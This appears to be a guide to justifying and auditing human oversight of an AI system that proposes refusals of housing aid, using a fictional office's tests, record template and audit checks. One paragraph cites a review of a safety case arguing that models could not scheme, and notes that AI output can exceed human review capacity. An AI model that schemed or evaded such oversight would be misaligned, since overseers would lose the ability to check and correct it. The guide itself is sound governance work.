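The interval treats the 50 results as independent, so if one caseworker accounts for most of the misses, the real uncertainty is greater. The office also can't use the test to grade individuals, because each caseworker sees too few errors. If five caseworkers each see ten errors and one catches seven, her interval runs from 40 to 89 per cent. Most importantly, the interval accounts only for chance variation. It doesn't account for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones, or for caseworkers who try harder because they know about the test.

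### When the evidence expires

The result applies only to the model version, caseworkers and workload that the office tested. AESIA asks deployers to pay special attention whenever a new version of the data or the model arrives. Suppose the provider fixes the problem with irregular incomes. Then 33 of the 50 seeded errors represent a mistake the system now rarely makes. If caseworkers caught 12 of the other 17, the interval for the share of those errors they catch runs from 47 to 87 per cent. The new version may also make mistakes that the test did not include. A better system can also be harder to oversee. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, notes that people have more trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as systems become more advanced.

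New staff also weaken the evidence, because the office has never tested them and inexperienced readers did worst in both the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. The office should test new caseworkers before letting them approve refusals on their own. Because the test includes so few errors per person, the office can use the result to spot a serious problem, but not to certify anyone.

A higher workload may be the easiest change to overlook, because the software and the people stay the same. If more refusals arrive and caseworkers cut each review from 12 minutes to eight, the test conditions no longer match the job. The office should record the time per file alongside the detection rate and treat the result as valid only while caseworkers have at least that much time for each file.

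Skills may fade even if nothing else changes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so different patients or the season could explain some of the drop. But a caseworker who spends a year agreeing with mostly correct proposals might also get worse at reading a file for herself.

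Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often organisations should repeat such tests. The housing office could reasonably start with a yearly test and an extra one after any major change to the model, the staff or the workload. Each test should use new seeded errors, because the caseworkers will remember the old ones.

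## Writing the record: contents, owners and updates

After finishing the seeded-error test, the housing office can write its justification record. The completed record below is about a page long. The office, people and dates are fictional.

Before the test, the office wrote down that it would accept at most 200 wrong refusals a year, and what it would do with each possible result. If caseworkers caught at least 40 of the 50 seeded errors, the head of the office could approve the system for a year. If they caught 34 to 39, she could approve it for six months. If they caught fewer than 34, the system would not launch. They caught 35, so she could approve it for six months.

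| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System, version and use | Eligibility software, version 4.1, which proposes refusals of housing aid. The office does not use it to detect fraud, rank applicants or set amounts. |
| Oversight level | Human-in-the-loop. The software holds each refusal letter until a caseworker has opened the full application and approved the refusal. If nobody acts, no letter goes out, and after five working days the file moves to the team leader. A caseworker can reject any proposal without asking a manager. |
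| Harm scenarios | The software takes a seasonal worker's best month for her usual income, the caseworker agrees, and the family loses a flat that the landlord was holding for 14 days. Annex A has eight more, including delays from the review itself. |
| Levels rejected | Checking a 10% sample afterwards: all 600 wrong letters would go out. One-day veto: letters would go out unread on busy days. Two reviews: 4,000 hours, and no evidence that the second would catch what the first missed. Caseworkers write each decision: 500 more hours; a trial will compare error rates by 30 June 2027. |
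| Evidence | Seeded-error test on version 4.1, 4 January to 1 February 2027: caseworkers caught 35 of 50 wrong refusals (70%, 95% interval 56 to 81%) and overturned 16 of 783 correct ones. They knew it was a test, so the everyday rate may be lower. Hold test, 19 and 20 December 2026: staff left 200 test proposals unapproved and no letter went out. |
| Assumptions | The system proposes 10,000 refusals a year. 6% are wrong, according to the provider's test report, which the office has not checked on its own applicants. Real errors resemble the seeded ones. |
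| Staffing and time | Five caseworkers share eight hours of review a day, enough for 40 files at 12 minutes each. Two trained substitutes cover absences. |
| Stopping and escalation | Any caseworker can halt all refusal letters from her screen, and tells the team leader within an hour. Caseworkers then decide applications by hand until the head of the office restarts the system. |
| Residual risk | About 180 wrong refusals a year (114 to 264 across the interval) and 188 wrong payments. During this six-month approval, about 90 wrong refusals (57 to 132). |
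| Approval | Author: T. Brandt, aid service manager. Challenger: H. Marsh, city risk office (objections in Annex B). Daily oversight: O. Pryce, team leader. Accepts the residual risk: I. Carvalho, head of the housing office, signed 12 February 2027. Launch: 1 March 2027. |
| Review triggers | A new model version or data source; any new use; more than 220 proposals a week on average over four weeks; less than 12 minutes of staff time per file; 15 or more wrong refusals in a quarterly re-check of 500 approved ones. |
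| Expiry | 31 August 2027. Without a new signature, the office switches the proposals off. |

An office that would rather adapt a published form can start from the template in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which is for organisations of any size. Its contents list has headings for intended and unintended uses, responsibilities, approval and monitoring, but none for the oversight level or the levels rejected. The office would probably have to add those fields.

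### What weak entries leave out

If the record describes the system only as an "AI-assisted eligibility tool", an auditor can't tell which model the office tested or what staff may do with it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots and similar systems, recommends naming the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the authority structure in the main claim. It also helps to list the uses the office has ruled out, so that if someone later ranks applicants with the same software, the record shows that nobody approved that use.

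A weak entry for the oversight level usually says something like "staff exercise appropriate human oversight". Even sophisticated organisations write this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's written argument that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims. The reviewers objected, among other things, that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that involved in practice. They also noted that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review. The housing office answers the first objection by writing down powers, deadlines and what happens if nobody acts.

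The staffing entry deals with the second objection. It gives the workload as 40 files at 12 minutes each, which an auditor can compare with the rota, because a phrase like "sufficient trained staff" can't be checked. The office has no spare capacity, so the record also mentions substitutes.

For the harm scenarios, the weak entry is "Risk of inaccurate decisions: medium", which doesn't follow any error through to the family it hurts.

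A weak record covers the rejected levels with a sentence such as "we considered alternatives and found human approval most suitable". The checklist in *Documentation*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes the alternative specifications an organisation considered and why it didn't choose them. The reasons matter because they show what would change the office's decision. For example, if the trial finds that caseworkers who write every decision themselves make far fewer mistakes, the office's main reason for rejecting that level no longer holds.

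A test result entry is stronger if it gives the date, the version, the number of errors and the most important reason to doubt the result. "Caseworkers achieved 70 per cent in testing" is accurate, but without those details a reader a year later would take the figure as settled. The assumptions entry should be equally frank, and "None" is almost never truthful there. The office should record that its calculation depends on the provider's figure of 6 per cent, which it hasn't checked on its own applicants.

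An entry such as "Staff may escalate concerns to management" leaves out who can stop the system and what happens to applications in the meantime. AESIA wants the immediate shutdown mechanism to be accompanied by a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system was supporting. A caseworker may not stop the software if they think doing so will leave hundreds of families without an answer. The plan also has to be realistic about staff time. At 15 minutes a file, deciding by hand the cases that caseworkers now review would take at least ten hours a day rather than eight.

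If a record says "Approved by the AI governance committee", an auditor has no specific person to question. "Reviewed annually" is similarly weak, because nothing happens if everyone forgets the review. An expiry date works only if the system stops when the date passes. In the residual risk entry, the office gives the range as well as the estimate, and calculates how much of the risk falls within the six months the head is signing for.

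### Linking claims to evidence

The specimen puts facts under headings, but a reader also needs to see how those facts support the decision. Engineers in aviation, railways and health care use assurance cases to show this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Lower-level claims rest on concrete evidence and support the claims above them.

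*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to a computer model of British airspace. It adds context to limit the scope of the argument and justifications to explain the team's reasoning. The ICO's *Annexe 5* separates the evidence from the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. The ICO is reviewing the annexe after a change in the law.

The housing office's main claim might be that reviewing every refusal once leaves at most 200 wrong refusals a year. That claim depends on three smaller claims.

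| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system proposes at most 600 wrong refusals a year | Provider's test report, and the expected volume | The provider tested it on other cities' applicants |
| No refusal letter goes out without approval | Hold test with 200 proposals | The provider could change the setting in an update |
| Caseworkers catch at least two thirds of the wrong refusals | 35 of 50 in the seeded-error test | The true rate could be as low as 56 per cent |

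If there are at most 600 wrong proposals, every one of them reaches a caseworker, and caseworkers catch at least two thirds, then at most 200 wrong letters go out. The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for the detection rate isn't strong enough. The office's best estimate is 180 wrong refusals, but it hasn't shown that the number will stay below 200, which is why the head could sign for only six months.

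Adding more evidence doesn't always help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling results without asking whether they share a weakness or apply to different conditions. For example, the provider might report that caseworkers in another city caught 90 of 100 seeded errors. Combined with the office's own 35 of 50, that makes a reassuring 125 of 150, or 83 per cent. But if those caseworkers read ten files a day on version 4.0, their result is weak evidence of how well people who share 40 files a day on version 4.1 catch errors.

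Offices increasingly have AI tools that can summarise test results or draft the record. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that such tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in an assurance case. The record's author should note where a tool did any of this and check its summaries against the original results.

### Who writes, who challenges and who signs

The aid service manager writes the housing record, because he knows how the office handles applications. AESIA wants managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors to take part in governing the system, and the author needs their help, but one person should be responsible for the text. Caseworkers should read the draft too, because they are the most likely to know that 12 minutes isn't enough for a self-employed applicant with three bank accounts.

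Someone else then has to look for faults in the record. *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which sets the US government's rules for high-impact AI, gives a workable procedure. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development checks the impact assessment for concerns and gaps. The agency has to include the reviewer's comments in the documentation and show them to the official who accepts the risk, and that official has to sign.

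In the housing case, the challenger objects that the confidence interval reaches well below two thirds and that nobody has checked the 6 per cent locally. The office answers by limiting the approval to six months and promising to re-check approved refusals every quarter. Both the objections and the answers stay in Annex B, so there would be a record of the warning even if the head had reasonably overruled the challenger.

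Teams may be tempted to skip the independent review because the system runs without it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared agencies' statements with their published inventories after the 3 April 2026 deadline for federal agencies to adopt the memo's safeguards. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it classed the tool as not high-impact.

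The head of the housing office accepts the residual risk because she has the power to reduce it and will understand the record better than the mayor would. Nobody above her needs to sign. The memo tells agency heads to delegate risk acceptance to appropriate officials to avoid delaying decisions.

The team leader handles daily oversight by watching the queue and the time per file, and reports when a trigger fires. The caseworkers still oversee individual decisions.

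The rules for changing the level should make it easier to tighten oversight than to relax it. If something looks wrong, the team leader can require a second review of irregular incomes the same afternoon. Only the head can relax oversight from approval to a veto, and only after the challenger has commented. Letters pile up while caseworkers do extra checks, so a tightening by the team leader could lapse after ten working days unless the head confirms it.

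### When the provider withholds evidence

The provider should supply error rates, known weaknesses, manuals and notice of updates, because it knows how it built the system. The deployer writes the harm scenarios, tests its own caseworkers and chooses the level, since these tasks require knowledge of its applicants and staff. AESIA also expects the provider to hand over governance guides that the deployer can adapt to its own procedures, and the deployer to run acceptance tests instead of assuming the manual is right. The housing office's weekend test, in which it left 200 proposals unapproved, is an example of an acceptance test.

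The ICO suggests that vendors offer customers a portfolio of evidence in advance. Buyers should ask for it before they sign the contract, while they still have bargaining power.

Suppose the provider quotes the 6 per cent error rate but refuses to show the test report because it contains trade secrets. The ICO's guidance on assurance cases describes keeping such sensitive evidence in a repository that only a limited group of overseers, assessors and auditors can open. The office could propose that its challenger read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

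If the provider still refuses, the office can measure the error rate itself. Memo 25-21 requires agencies without access to a system's code, model or data to test it another way, such as querying it and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Querying is safer where possible, since a vendor that sees the test data could tune the system to it. The memo also recommends that agencies make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

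The office could run old applications through the system until it had 1,000 proposed refusals, then ask experienced caseworkers to decide each case from scratch. At 12 minutes a file, this would take 200 hours. If they found 60 wrong refusals, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run from about 4.7 to 7.6 per cent. That is a lot of work to replace a report the provider already has, but it would give the office an error rate for its own applicants, which the report could not.

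The office cannot reproduce some evidence from outside, such as which groups were missing from the training data. It should write down what it asked for, when it asked and what the provider answered, and plan as if the missing answer were unfavourable. For example, it might keep self-employed applicants out of the system or choose another product. "The provider has confirmed that the system is accurate" is about the weakest entry an office can write, because it leaves families with a risk the office has not examined.

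### Versions, dates and exceptions

The ICO's documentation checklist includes tracking each model update and how the versions differ, so that an organisation can explain why two versions reached different results. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reports a similar proposal that deployers record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what problems they met.

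The record needs version numbers, just as the software does. The housing office could call the February record version 1.0. Correcting a job title makes it version 1.1 and needs no signature. Changing the oversight level, the use, the staffing or the limit on wrong refusals makes it version 2.0, and the challenger and the head must review it again. The office locks old versions but keeps them readable. It also stores the model and record versions with each decision, so if a family appeals in October against a refusal from April, the office can show which reasons applied in April.

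The head signed the record more than two weeks before the launch. Signing before launch matters because an office that has already caused harm can usually think of a good reason for the oversight level it used. A date typed on the first page is weak evidence of when the record was signed, so the office should send the signed record to a body outside the team, such as the city archive, whose system adds its own timestamp.

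Many offices will already be running a system without a record. They should write one now and date it the day they write it, even though this admits a gap, because backdating it would be forgery. The record should state when the system launched and separate the evidence the office had at launch from what it gathered later.

The office sometimes needs to make an exception to its rules. Suppose two new caseworkers start in April and can't take the seeded-error test until May. The office could let them approve refusals if an experienced colleague reads each file before the letter goes out. It should record the rule it is suspending, the reason, the substitute safeguard, the person who allowed the exception and the end date, say 31 May. On that day, the software removes the new caseworkers' power to approve unless they have taken the test and shown no serious problem.

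When a US agency waives a minimum practice under Memo 25-21, its chief AI officer can't delegate responsibility for the waiver and has to certify every year that it is still valid. Yearly review is better than none, but one official could keep renewing the waiver indefinitely. A waiver that expires automatically on a set date is stricter. If the housing office extends the same exception three times, it has changed the rule in practice and should write a new version of the record.

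### What reopens the decision

Many records call for a review after "significant changes" without defining them. Memo 25-21 usefully defines a significant modification as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. For example, if the city closes its advice centre and applicants start sending in incomplete forms, the January test may be misleading even though the model is the same.

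Someone has to decide whether a change is significant, and that person may be busy or reluctant to reopen the question. Numerical triggers don't require a judgment about each change, but the office has to choose the numbers sensibly.

Caseworkers can review 200 proposals a week, which is also the average number expected, so a trigger at 200 would fire all the time. At 220 a week, the queue grows by 20 a week and reaches 80, or two days' work, after four weeks. That is early enough to add staff before caseworkers start to rush.

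The trigger for a fall in the detection rate is based on the quarterly re-check of 500 approved refusals. In each re-check, a senior colleague should find about 10 wrong refusals if the detection rate is 70 per cent and about 19 if it is 40 per cent. With the trigger set at 15 wrong refusals, the office would get a false alarm in about 6 per cent of re-checks while the rate was still 70 per cent, and would notice a fall to 40 per cent about five times in six. A lower trigger would miss fewer real declines but cause more false alarms. These odds assume that the senior colleague recognises every wrong refusal she reads, which is optimistic.

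The office also has to write down what it will do when a trigger fires. It should not use a new model version until someone has tested it. It can keep using the system when volume rises, because unapproved letters stay in the queue. After a re-check with poor results, the head should decide within a few days whether to suspend the system, since each week of delay could mean several more wrong refusals.

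*Accountable partial understanding* argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and a change process that people manage, but AI systems can change too quickly for anyone to maintain the argument by hand. It recommends tracking changes in the assumptions and "invalidation events", which undermine part of the argument. In the housing record, a new model version puts the seeded-error result in doubt, while a change to the letter settings undermines only the hold test.

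If the provider updated the model every week, the office couldn't run a 167-hour test each time. It could ask the provider to keep the office on a fixed version for six months. If that weren't possible, it could run the same 833 test files through each new version and bring the caseworkers back only if the proposals changed noticeably. This would miss any new kind of error that doesn't appear in the old files.

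### When a tool bought to advise starts to decide

Numerical triggers won't catch everything, because a system's role can change without any update or rise in volume, even when all the paperwork is in order. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach (2026) describes how a tool that an organisation introduced to support decisions can end up making them, because people defer to its output and sign off as a formality.

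Suppose the housing office also buys a tool that scores applications by urgency, so that caseworkers know which to read first. In spring, the record accurately describes the tool as advisory, under human-in-control oversight. By autumn the city has only 30 emergency flats a month, and caseworkers fill them from the top of the list. The software has not changed, but its score now determines who gets a flat, and no human reviews the application of a family in 45th place.

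Nobody at the office did anything obviously wrong. The staff followed the list because it was usually right and they were short of time. A check on whether they followed the procedure would find no problem, because the procedure didn't require them to read every file.

Erpenbach proposes pairing such checks with a "functional continuity review" to check whether the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as when the organisation approved it. At each review, the office should write down what the system now does, who relies on it and whether that is still the role it approved. It should also ask the people who act on the system's output, since the colleague who allocates flats, for example, may never have heard that the score was only advice.

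The essay gives no figures on how often this happens, and its examples are general. But the mechanism is believable, given how readily the radiologists in the mammogram experiment went along with wrong suggestions. The housing office could check for it by counting how many families got a flat each month against the tool's ranking. If the count is zero for several months, the tool may be excellent, but the office should assess it as a system that makes decisions.

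Once the office knows that the system's role has changed, it can restore the old role by having caseworkers read every file before they allocate the flats. Or it can accept the new role and write a new record, with harm scenarios and tests for a system that ranks families. It can't keep the old record and only remind staff that the score is advice.

### A half-page record for a low-risk tool

Few tools warrant a 167-hour test, and the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sets a much lighter standard for ordinary uses. An agency writes down what someone must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. It adds a review log only if that seems appropriate, and a process for auditing the log only if the use needs one. According to the guidance, an approval that staff already give, such as signing a document, sending it or closing a ticket, is enough in many cases.

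The housing office might use software to draft the minutes of its planning meetings. Its record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and use | Transcription software, version 2.3, which drafts minutes of internal planning meetings. Staff do not use it in meetings about applicants. |
| What the reviewer checks | Names, dates, amounts, and who agreed to do what |
| Who reviews and approves | The person who chaired the meeting. Sending the minutes counts as approval. |
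| Harm if wrong | Someone misses a task. Any participant can correct the minutes. |
| Owner | The office manager, who can switch the tool off |
| Next review | Before any new use, and by 28 February 2028 |

This version still covers the use, the powers, the harm, the owner and the next review, but leaves out the rejected levels, the tests, the calculation of residual risk and the separate challenger. The email that circulates the minutes shows who approved them and when. It doesn't show that the chair read them, but that matters little. For repetitive work, such as using software to read text from scanned forms, Oregon accepts that checking a sample may be enough.

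Oregon also wants reviewers to be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". That standard suits meeting minutes, where a mistake means the chair has to send an apology, but it wouldn't be enough for a refusal of housing aid, because the family bears the harm even if the caseworker accepts the blame. Oregon asks for a more detailed account of risks, reviews and safeguards when a use is flagged as higher risk.

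A lighter standard gives people a reason to call their tools low-risk. FedScoop found that the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products, which exempted them from the risk management requirements. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the short record should include the organisation's reason, and someone other than the tool's owner should agree with it.

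## Testing whether the record is sufficient

A few weeks after launch, an auditor from the city's internal audit department asks the housing office for its justification record. She begins with a desk review, reading documents and holding a few interviews before she looks at operating logs. She wants to know whether the office had good enough reasons for having a caseworker approve every refusal, and whether she could show a skeptic that it did.

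### The auditor and her criteria

H. Marsh of the city risk office can't carry out the audit, because Marsh challenged the record before the head signed it and would be checking the results of that advice. ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing management systems, recommends that internal auditors be independent of the function they audit wherever practicable. It also recommends judging competence across the audit team as a whole. Here, the team needs someone who knows housing aid and someone who can tell what can be concluded from 35 out of 50.

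ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies only to bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It requires their auditors to be competent in AI, and it builds on general certification rules that forbid certifiers from advising clients on the management system they certify. The city's auditor doesn't have to follow it, but if the office shows her an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, she can ask whether the certifier met ISO/IEC 42006 and ever looked at the refusals.

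The auditor writes down her criteria before she reads the evidence: the laws in force on that date, the city's policy on automated decisions, the contract with the provider, the instructions for use, and the specific promises in the record. If she chose them afterwards, she could pick criteria that would make any file pass or fail.

Organisations may also dispute the criteria when they dislike the result. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits the Dutch central government, tested nine government algorithms. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that the government had no framework of basic requirements, so the Court had developed one the year before in consultation with many government organisations. Several of the audited organisations still rejected some or all of the Court's conclusions. In the full report, *Algoritmes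 getoetst*, the Court was able to reply that it had taken its requirements from existing laws, guidelines and standards rather than inventing them.

### Is every system on the list?

A good record for one system doesn't help if the office runs another that nobody has listed. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit) asked 70 Dutch government organisations which AI systems they used, were trying out or had dropped. They listed 433, of which 120 were in use. Only 22 of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register, although not every system had to be there. The Court didn't verify the lists, and one organisation worried that it might be unknowingly acquiring AI in ordinary software, so the real number may be higher.

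To find systems missing from the inventory, the auditor has to use other sources. If she picks ten systems from the inventory and finds a record for each, she learns nothing about an eleventh that isn't listed. She could go through a year of software invoices, ask caseworkers which tools they use, and check whether each tool is in the inventory. If the invoices include the tool that ranks applications by urgency but the inventory doesn't, that omission is a finding, however good the record for the eligibility software is.

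The auditor also checks how the office classified each system. In the 2024 study, three organisations classified fingerprint-comparison systems differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. The AI Act classifies systems by use, so the classes may differ because the organisations used the systems differently. But the Court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk class.

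Risk assessments were often missing too. The organisations reported one for only 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial, and they had made none for a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk. Some told the Court that a full assessment took a lot of time and that they didn't know when it was good enough.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Financial auditors have well-developed rules on when evidence is good enough. They look for "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", the term used in both ISA 500, the international standard, and *AS 1105*, the standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States. Both cover financial statement audits, but the ideas work well for an oversight record.

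"Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more of it when the risk is greater. "Appropriate" refers to its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Under AS 1105, an auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. If the office has training certificates for all five caseworkers, adding certificates for the two substitutes won't show how many errors any of them catch.

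AS 1105 generally treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original document. Staff interviews alone are not enough to show that a control works.

The provider's test report comes from outside the office, but it is hardly independent evidence of how often the software is wrong, because the provider wants to keep the contract. The auditor can at least ask the provider for the report directly, in case the office left out the pages on self-employed applicants.

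(The board behind ISA 500 is revising it. The proposals that the IAASB (2026) published are open for comment until 15 December 2026, so for now an auditor should cite the existing edition.)

The auditor next checks the claim that no letter goes out without approval. The evidence is the hold test of 19 and 20 December 2026, in which staff left 200 proposals unapproved. Those days were a Saturday and a Sunday, so the test shows only that the software held the letters over a weekend. The office promises to hold them for as long as nobody acts, and to pass each file to the team leader after five working days. Nobody has tested either promise. The entry also gives no version number, so the office may have tested a version earlier than 4.1. The auditor has no reason to doubt the result, but it supports less than the office claims.

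### Could a stranger follow the file?

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, on audit documentation, contains a useful test. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB originally proposed borrowing this test from the standards for US government audits, according to the background notes to *Auditing Standard No. 3*, an earlier version of *AS 1215*.

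AS 1215 covers the auditor's own papers, but she can apply the same test to the housing record. She could give the file to an aid manager from another city and ask why the head approved the system for six months rather than a year.

The manager would get stuck because the record leaves out the limit of 200 wrong refusals and the rule that linked each possible test result to a decision. The approval period depends on both. The office wrote them down before the test, but in a separate memo. The aid service manager could quickly explain them, but under AS 1215 an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but can't replace it. The office should attach the memo to the record and note who added it, when and why.

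AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions. The housing office already keeps objections in Annex B and should keep failed tests too. According to the notes to the earlier standard, ticked and initialled steps can't be the only proof that somebody did the work.

### Checklists and tests

The auditor could do most of this with a checklist, but a completed checklist would not show that the oversight works. Langer and colleagues give examples of items: the overseer knows about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. Checking such a list takes little effort, and auditors already work this way in other fields. But the housing office could tick every box while its caseworkers caught only 40 per cent of the errors. The list would also never be complete, since someone could always add another requirement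 on, say, the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

The alternative is an empirical test, such as the office's seeded-error test or an experiment comparing several oversight designs. Such a test produces real evidence of effectiveness, but it takes time and people who know how to run it, and the results may not hold elsewhere.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by adding an empirical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but ineffective oversight can also produce a clear checklist result. All five caseworkers have certificates and the stop button works, so the auditor would see no reason to run a test.

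Auditors would do better to choose between a checklist and a test based on the possible harm. A checklist is enough for software that drafts meeting minutes, but a system that proposes refusals of housing aid needs a test even if every item on the checklist is complete.

Langer and colleagues also raise a harder problem. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always explain afterwards why its own was the best available. If the caseworkers had caught only 25 of the 50 seeded errors, the office could have recorded that as a good result for such difficult files.

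### Checking the dates

The housing office's best answer to that problem is the order in which it did things. The auditor needs to find that the office set its limit before the test began on 4 January, that the test ended on 1 February, that Marsh objected before the head signed on 12 February, and that the launch followed on 1 March. She checks these dates against sources the team doesn't control, such as the city archive's timestamp and the email that sent Marsh the draft.

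If the dates are accurate, the office has a good answer to the charge that it set its limit in hindsight. It could not have loosened the limit after seeing the result, and its rule gave it six months when it would presumably have preferred a year.

But dates don't make up for the missing standard. The office could have set a limit of 400 wrong refusals in advance, and caseworkers who caught only a third of the errors would have met it. It could also have seeded easy errors, or run the test three times and filed only the best result.

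The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every test run, including any the office abandoned. She should also ask why the office chose 200, and what it would have taken to aim for 150, which would require caseworkers to catch 75 per cent of the errors. If the office has no answer, the limit is arbitrary even though it was set early. Even if it can answer, somebody still has to decide whether 200 wrongly refused families a year is acceptable, and an auditor can't make that decision for the city.

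### Would the same reasons support another level?

Some reasons are true but would fit almost any choice. "A person must remain responsible for decisions that affect families" could justify approval, a veto or a weekly review. The auditor finds such reasons by replacing the oversight level the office chose with a neighbouring one and rereading the argument to see which reasons still fit.

The limit of 200 wrong refusals rules out checking a 10 per cent sample, which would leave 558. One review would leave 180 and two would leave 54, so either meets the limit. The office gave reasonable grounds for rejecting the second review.

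Its argument against a one-day veto is weaker. It wrote only that letters would go out unread on busy days, without estimating how many. A letter that goes out unread has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong. With a review, 1.8 per cent of the proposals end in a wrong refusal. Each unread letter therefore adds 0.042 wrong refusals on average, and if *u* letters a year go out unread, the veto leaves

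180 + 0.042*u*

wrong refusals. This stays within the limit of 200 as long as *u* is no more than 476. On a day when 80 refusals arrive, 40 go out unread. The office could have 11 such days a year and still meet its own limit.

So the recorded reason doesn't yet rule out a veto. The office may well have better reasons. Its figures might show 30 busy days a year, or it might argue that letters shouldn't go out by default when caseworkers are ill. The auditor finds that the reason is incomplete, not that the office chose the wrong level.

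### Records written to confirm a decision

The best-known warning about this kind of document comes from aviation. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe to fly, which its manufacturer had helped prepare only a few years earlier.

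Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who worked on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and missed the main dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and that the accident could have been prevented.

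Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns that people who have to argue that something is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod shows what happens when people write one badly. Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who know the system write them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter form of the method, which asks authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. Defenders also point out that a written argument is much easier to criticize than an unspoken assumption.

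The defenders have the stronger argument, but only if someone actually challenges the case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A second signature in the housing record is therefore weak evidence that anyone challenged the case. The auditor should look in Annex B for an objection that led to a change. She will find that the office shortened the approval after Marsh objected.

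Auditors can be biased too, either for or against management's claims. The revised international standard on fraud requires them to design procedures that favour neither evidence that supports those claims nor evidence that contradicts them (IAASB, *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). Before they finish, they must also consider whether their risk assessment still fits what they found. In the housing office, an auditor would get a distorted picture from either Marsh's objections or the test report alone.

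### Did the owner have the authority?

I. Carvalho, the head of the housing office, accepted the residual risk on the assumption that she could hire more caseworkers or withdraw the system. The auditor checks that assumption against the city's rules on who may decide what, the office's budget and the contract. If the contract runs for three years and only the mayor can end it, Carvalho could still switch off the proposals, but the city would keep paying for software it didn't use, and she would be under pressure to switch them on again. The auditor should report this even though Carvalho signed in good faith.

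The auditor can also check what she saw before she signed by looking at the attachments to the email requesting her signature. If she received only the one-page record and not Annex B, she didn't know about the objections when she accepted the risk.

Outsourcing can unintentionally weaken an owner's authority. One algorithm in the 2022 Dutch audit checked the quality of passport photographs for the National Office for Identity Data. An outside supplier had developed it and ran it under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office was still responsible for the algorithm but couldn't check whether it worked as intended or which characteristics of the photographs it used.

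### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor asks a further question before she writes a finding.

| Warning sign | What the auditor asks next | Answer that would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner signed after the launch | What did the office know on launch day? | Dated notes and results from before the launch, kept apart from later evidence |
| The text matches another system's record | Which facts apply only to this use? | Harm scenarios and figures from the office's own cases |
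| All the evidence supports the choice | Where are the objections and failed tests? | A file of them, with what the office changed or why it changed nothing |
| The result only just meets the limit | When did you set the limit, and how often did you run the test? | A limit with an outside timestamp from before the first run, and a list of all runs |
| Every performance figure comes from the provider | Who has checked them on your own applicants? | A local test, or a date for one and a safeguard until then |
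| The office calls every alternative "unsuitable" | What result would have made you choose the next lighter level? | A number, and where it comes from |
| A junior employee accepts the risk | Could you stop the system tomorrow? | A written delegation that covers stopping it and paying for changes |
| The tests cover an older version | What has changed since then? | The provider's list of changes, and new tests of the parts they affect |
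| A checklist has initials but no attachments | What did you look at before you initialled this? | The documents themselves, with dates |
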